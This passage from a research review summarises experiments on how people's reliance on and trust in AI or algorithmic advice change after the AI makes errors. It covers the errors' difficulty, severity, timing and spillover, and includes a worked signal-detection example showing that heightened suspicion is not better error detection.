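Other researchers have people make an estimate, see advice and then revise the estimate. Schultze and Darrah, in *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?*, point out that most of these studies find either no difference between human and algorithmic advice or a preference for the algorithm. They designed an experiment to give algorithm aversion the best chance of appearing, but people still relied more on advice they thought came from an algorithm. Darrah, Cheung and colleagues, in *Algorithm Appreciation Rather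 than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, report two more experiments that failed to find aversion. People's wish to keep control can't fully explain why these findings conflict with the 2015 results, because the participants who chose between the model and another person gave up control either way.

People can prefer an algorithm to a human adviser and still use it less after it makes a mistake. *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use* describes 401 people who made financial predictions for 18 days and tended to use an algorithm's advice less when it was inaccurate.

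Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) argue that errors can increase trust and reliance when people see them as opportunities for the algorithm to learn. This fits the 2015 experiments, where participants thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes. But if a hospital's tool doesn't change until the supplier's next update, telling staff that it learns from its errors would give them a false reason to trust it.

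### Errors on easy and hard tasks

AI systems sometimes fail at tasks that people find easy and succeed at tasks that people find hard. An error on an easy task might seem more damning, because a person who can't do something simple usually can't do anything harder. For instance, Müller's participants gave lower ratings when the AI missed someone in plain sight.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 577 adults in the United States. Participants watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of these six versions.

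Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the instructions themselves. Each success earned 50 cents. The computer drew a random price for each diagram, and people whose bid was at least that high paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what they think the chance is worth. Anthis and colleagues had registered their hypotheses in advance.

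| Hypothesis | Did it hold? |
|---|---|
| More errors reduce use | Yes |
| Errors on easy tasks reduce use more than errors on hard tasks | No (average bids of 23 and 25 cents) |
| The gap between easy and hard is larger after several errors than after one | No |
| Three easy-task errors reduce use at least as much as five hard-task errors | Yes |
| One easy-task error reduces use at least as much as three hard-task errors | No |

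The fourth result is not evidence that errors on easy tasks affect bids more than errors on hard tasks. The researchers counted the hypothesis as true if bids after three easy-task errors were less than 5 cents above bids after five hard-task errors. Going from three errors to five lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents on average, so the hypothesis could hold even if difficulty made no difference.

Some other results suggest that task difficulty may matter a little. Errors on easy tasks lowered people's general expectations of AI more than errors on hard tasks did. People who rarely read or watched anything about AI also bid less after five easy-task errors than after five hard-task errors, but this result comes from an analysis the researchers hadn't planned.

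The number of errors also mattered surprisingly little. The last column below shows what someone would bid if they cared only about the money and expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen.

| Errors in ten diagrams | Average bid | Bid based on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

As errors rose from one to five, the bid should have fallen by 20 cents, but participants lowered theirs by only 6. The comparison is rough, because people may have doubted their own ability to write instructions or disliked the extra work. Still, they seem to have started out cautious and then reacted too little to what they saw, which algorithm aversion would not predict. Similarly, three early errors in a row made little difference to Beck and colleagues' participants.

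### When the error comes and how bad it is

In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to imagine being either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media. Each person saw an AI classify 14 images. For most participants, it wrongly flagged one harmless image, which came first, last or in between. The mistake was either severe or mild, according to ratings from an earlier group. The other participants saw no mistakes. At the end, everyone rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5.

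Participants' trust was lowest when a severe error came last, averaging 2.72, compared with 3.35 when a mild error came last. Yet if the AI's reliability stays the same, thirteen right answers and one wrong one are equally good evidence of it in any order. Averaged over all timings, trust was 3.03 in the severe conditions and 3.27 in the mild ones. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

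People may give extra weight to whatever happened most recently. An early error also leaves time for later correct answers to restore trust. One social media moderator thought the tool was bad after it got the first image wrong but changed their mind when it got the rest right. But participants gave their ratings straight after the last image, so the experiment can't show whether a late error would still matter the next day.

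Freel and colleagues conclude that late, severe errors damage trust in military settings but not on social media, but the evidence for this contrast is weak. Compared with no errors, a severe error at the end lowered trust by 0.85 points in the military setting and 0.55 points on social media, and only the military drop was statistically significant. With about 23 people in each of the 16 groups, the true drops could easily be the same size. In the main analysis, the setting had no significant effect, either alone or in combination with timing or severity. When the researchers left out the groups that saw no errors, the combined effect of timing and severity was no longer significant.

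Participants also never had to accept or override anything. Trust ratings are a poor substitute for observing those decisions. The Greek teachers, for example, reported less trust in the AI but corrected its harsh marks less.

### After an apparent mistake

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied how people reacted to an AI over many decisions. (A DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the information people receive.) Their 377 participants looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. Participants then saw an AI's prediction, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimate. The AI was right about 76% of the time. Participants' first estimates were on the right side of 50% about 62% of the time, and their final estimates about 66% of the time.

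Participants never learned anyone's true age, so they couldn't know for certain when the AI was wrong. Kovach and colleagues therefore looked for cases where it would have seemed obviously wrong to the participant. They counted a case if it met four conditions:

- The participant's first estimate was at most 10% or at least 90%.
- The AI contradicted it.
- The participant then moved by no more than 5 percentage points.
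- The participant had revised at least one earlier estimate.

The AI made an obvious mistake in 3,122 cases, about 5% of the total. On the next photograph, participants revised their estimate 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% in all other cases. An obvious mistake seems to have roughly halved people's willingness to listen to the AI.

But the same gap could appear even if the mistakes had no effect on anyone. Suppose half of the participants revise 4% of their estimates and the other half revise 40%, whatever the AI did last time. Stubborn people are more likely to ignore the AI when it contradicts them, so they will account for most of the apparent mistakes. If they account for 80% of them, the revision rate on the next photograph will be

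0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 40% = 11.2%

while the rate over all photographs is 22%. The apparent mistakes would identify people who rarely revise, without making anybody revise less.

Kovach and colleagues recognised this problem and repeated the analysis, adjusting for each participant's usual behaviour, the round, the participant's first estimate and the AI's recommendation. The difference in how often people revised shrank from 11.3 percentage points to 0.7, which could be chance. People did move slightly less towards the AI after an apparent mistake, by a statistically significant 0.7 points on the probability scale. The researchers call the evidence only suggestive. To measure the effect properly, they would have to give randomly chosen participants an obviously wrong recommendation and compare their later decisions with those of the other participants.

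People who disagree with an AI do not always decide that it has made a mistake. Participants who had put the chance that someone was over 21 at 10% or less raised their estimate from 2.5% to 31.8% on average after the AI said "More likely Over 21". Many of them evidently doubted themselves rather than the AI.

### Distrust that carries over to other tasks

If a tool is bad at one task, a reviewer may trust it less on another. *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this with 611 people who played farmers and predicted how much water two fictional crops needed. Participants got a simple rule that made one crop easy to predict, but they had to work out the other for themselves. For each crop, they could make their own prediction or leave it to an AI. The AI either made the best possible predictions for both crops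 or made systematic errors on one.

The AI's errors on one crop changed how much people used it for the other, even though the two crops were unrelated and people had no reason to change. People used the AI less for the easy crop when it made errors on the hard one, although its predictions for the easy crop were still as good as possible. But they used it more for the hard crop when it made errors on the easy one.

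A possible explanation for the second result is that people saw the AI as a specialist. If it was bad at the task they had mastered, they may have assumed it was good at others. This is only a guess, but the result does mean distrust doesn't always spread to other tasks.

In real work, an error on one task can be a good reason to doubt a tool on another, because the same company may have built and tested both functions. But the error is weaker evidence than the tool's record on the second task. Erlei and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who sees an AI fail on rare illnesses and then stops using it for common ones, where it would have helped.

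They also found moderate evidence that rare, large errors put people off more than frequent, small ones. People were more willing to leave the hard crop to the best possible AI when it was usually slightly off than when it was occasionally far off. They seem to have been less confident in their own predictions when almost nobody could get one exactly right.

### Why lower reliance isn't better detection

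Suppose a radiologist's tool gets 20 of 1,000 scans wrong. At first, her sensitivity to its errors (d′) is 2 and her criterion for flagging them (c) is 1. Then the tool makes an alarming mistake, and she becomes more suspicious of everything it produces.

| Her reaction to the mistake | c | Errors caught, out of 20 | Right outputs changed, out of 980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 | 22 |
| As if the odds of an error had doubled | 0.65 | 13 | 48 |
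| Much stronger suspicion | 0 | 17 | 156 |

If she reacts very strongly, her catch rate rises from 50% to 84%, but her d′ is still 2, so the incident hasn't made her better at telling errors from correct outputs. She catches about 7 more errors and wrongly overrides more than 130 additional correct outputs. This is worthwhile only if an undetected error is at least 20 times as bad as a needless override.

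Noticing an error can help her detect others if it teaches her what such errors look like or which scans are likely to contain them. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 scans are of babies, and that half of the tool's 20 errors are among them. If she lowers her criterion from 1 to 0 for babies' scans and keeps it at 1 for adults', she will catch about 3 more errors and change only about 5 more correct outputs. She would have to keep an alarming mistake on a baby's scan from affecting how she reads adults' scans. Erlei and colleagues' participants had trouble with this kind of separation even when the tasks involved two unrelated crops.
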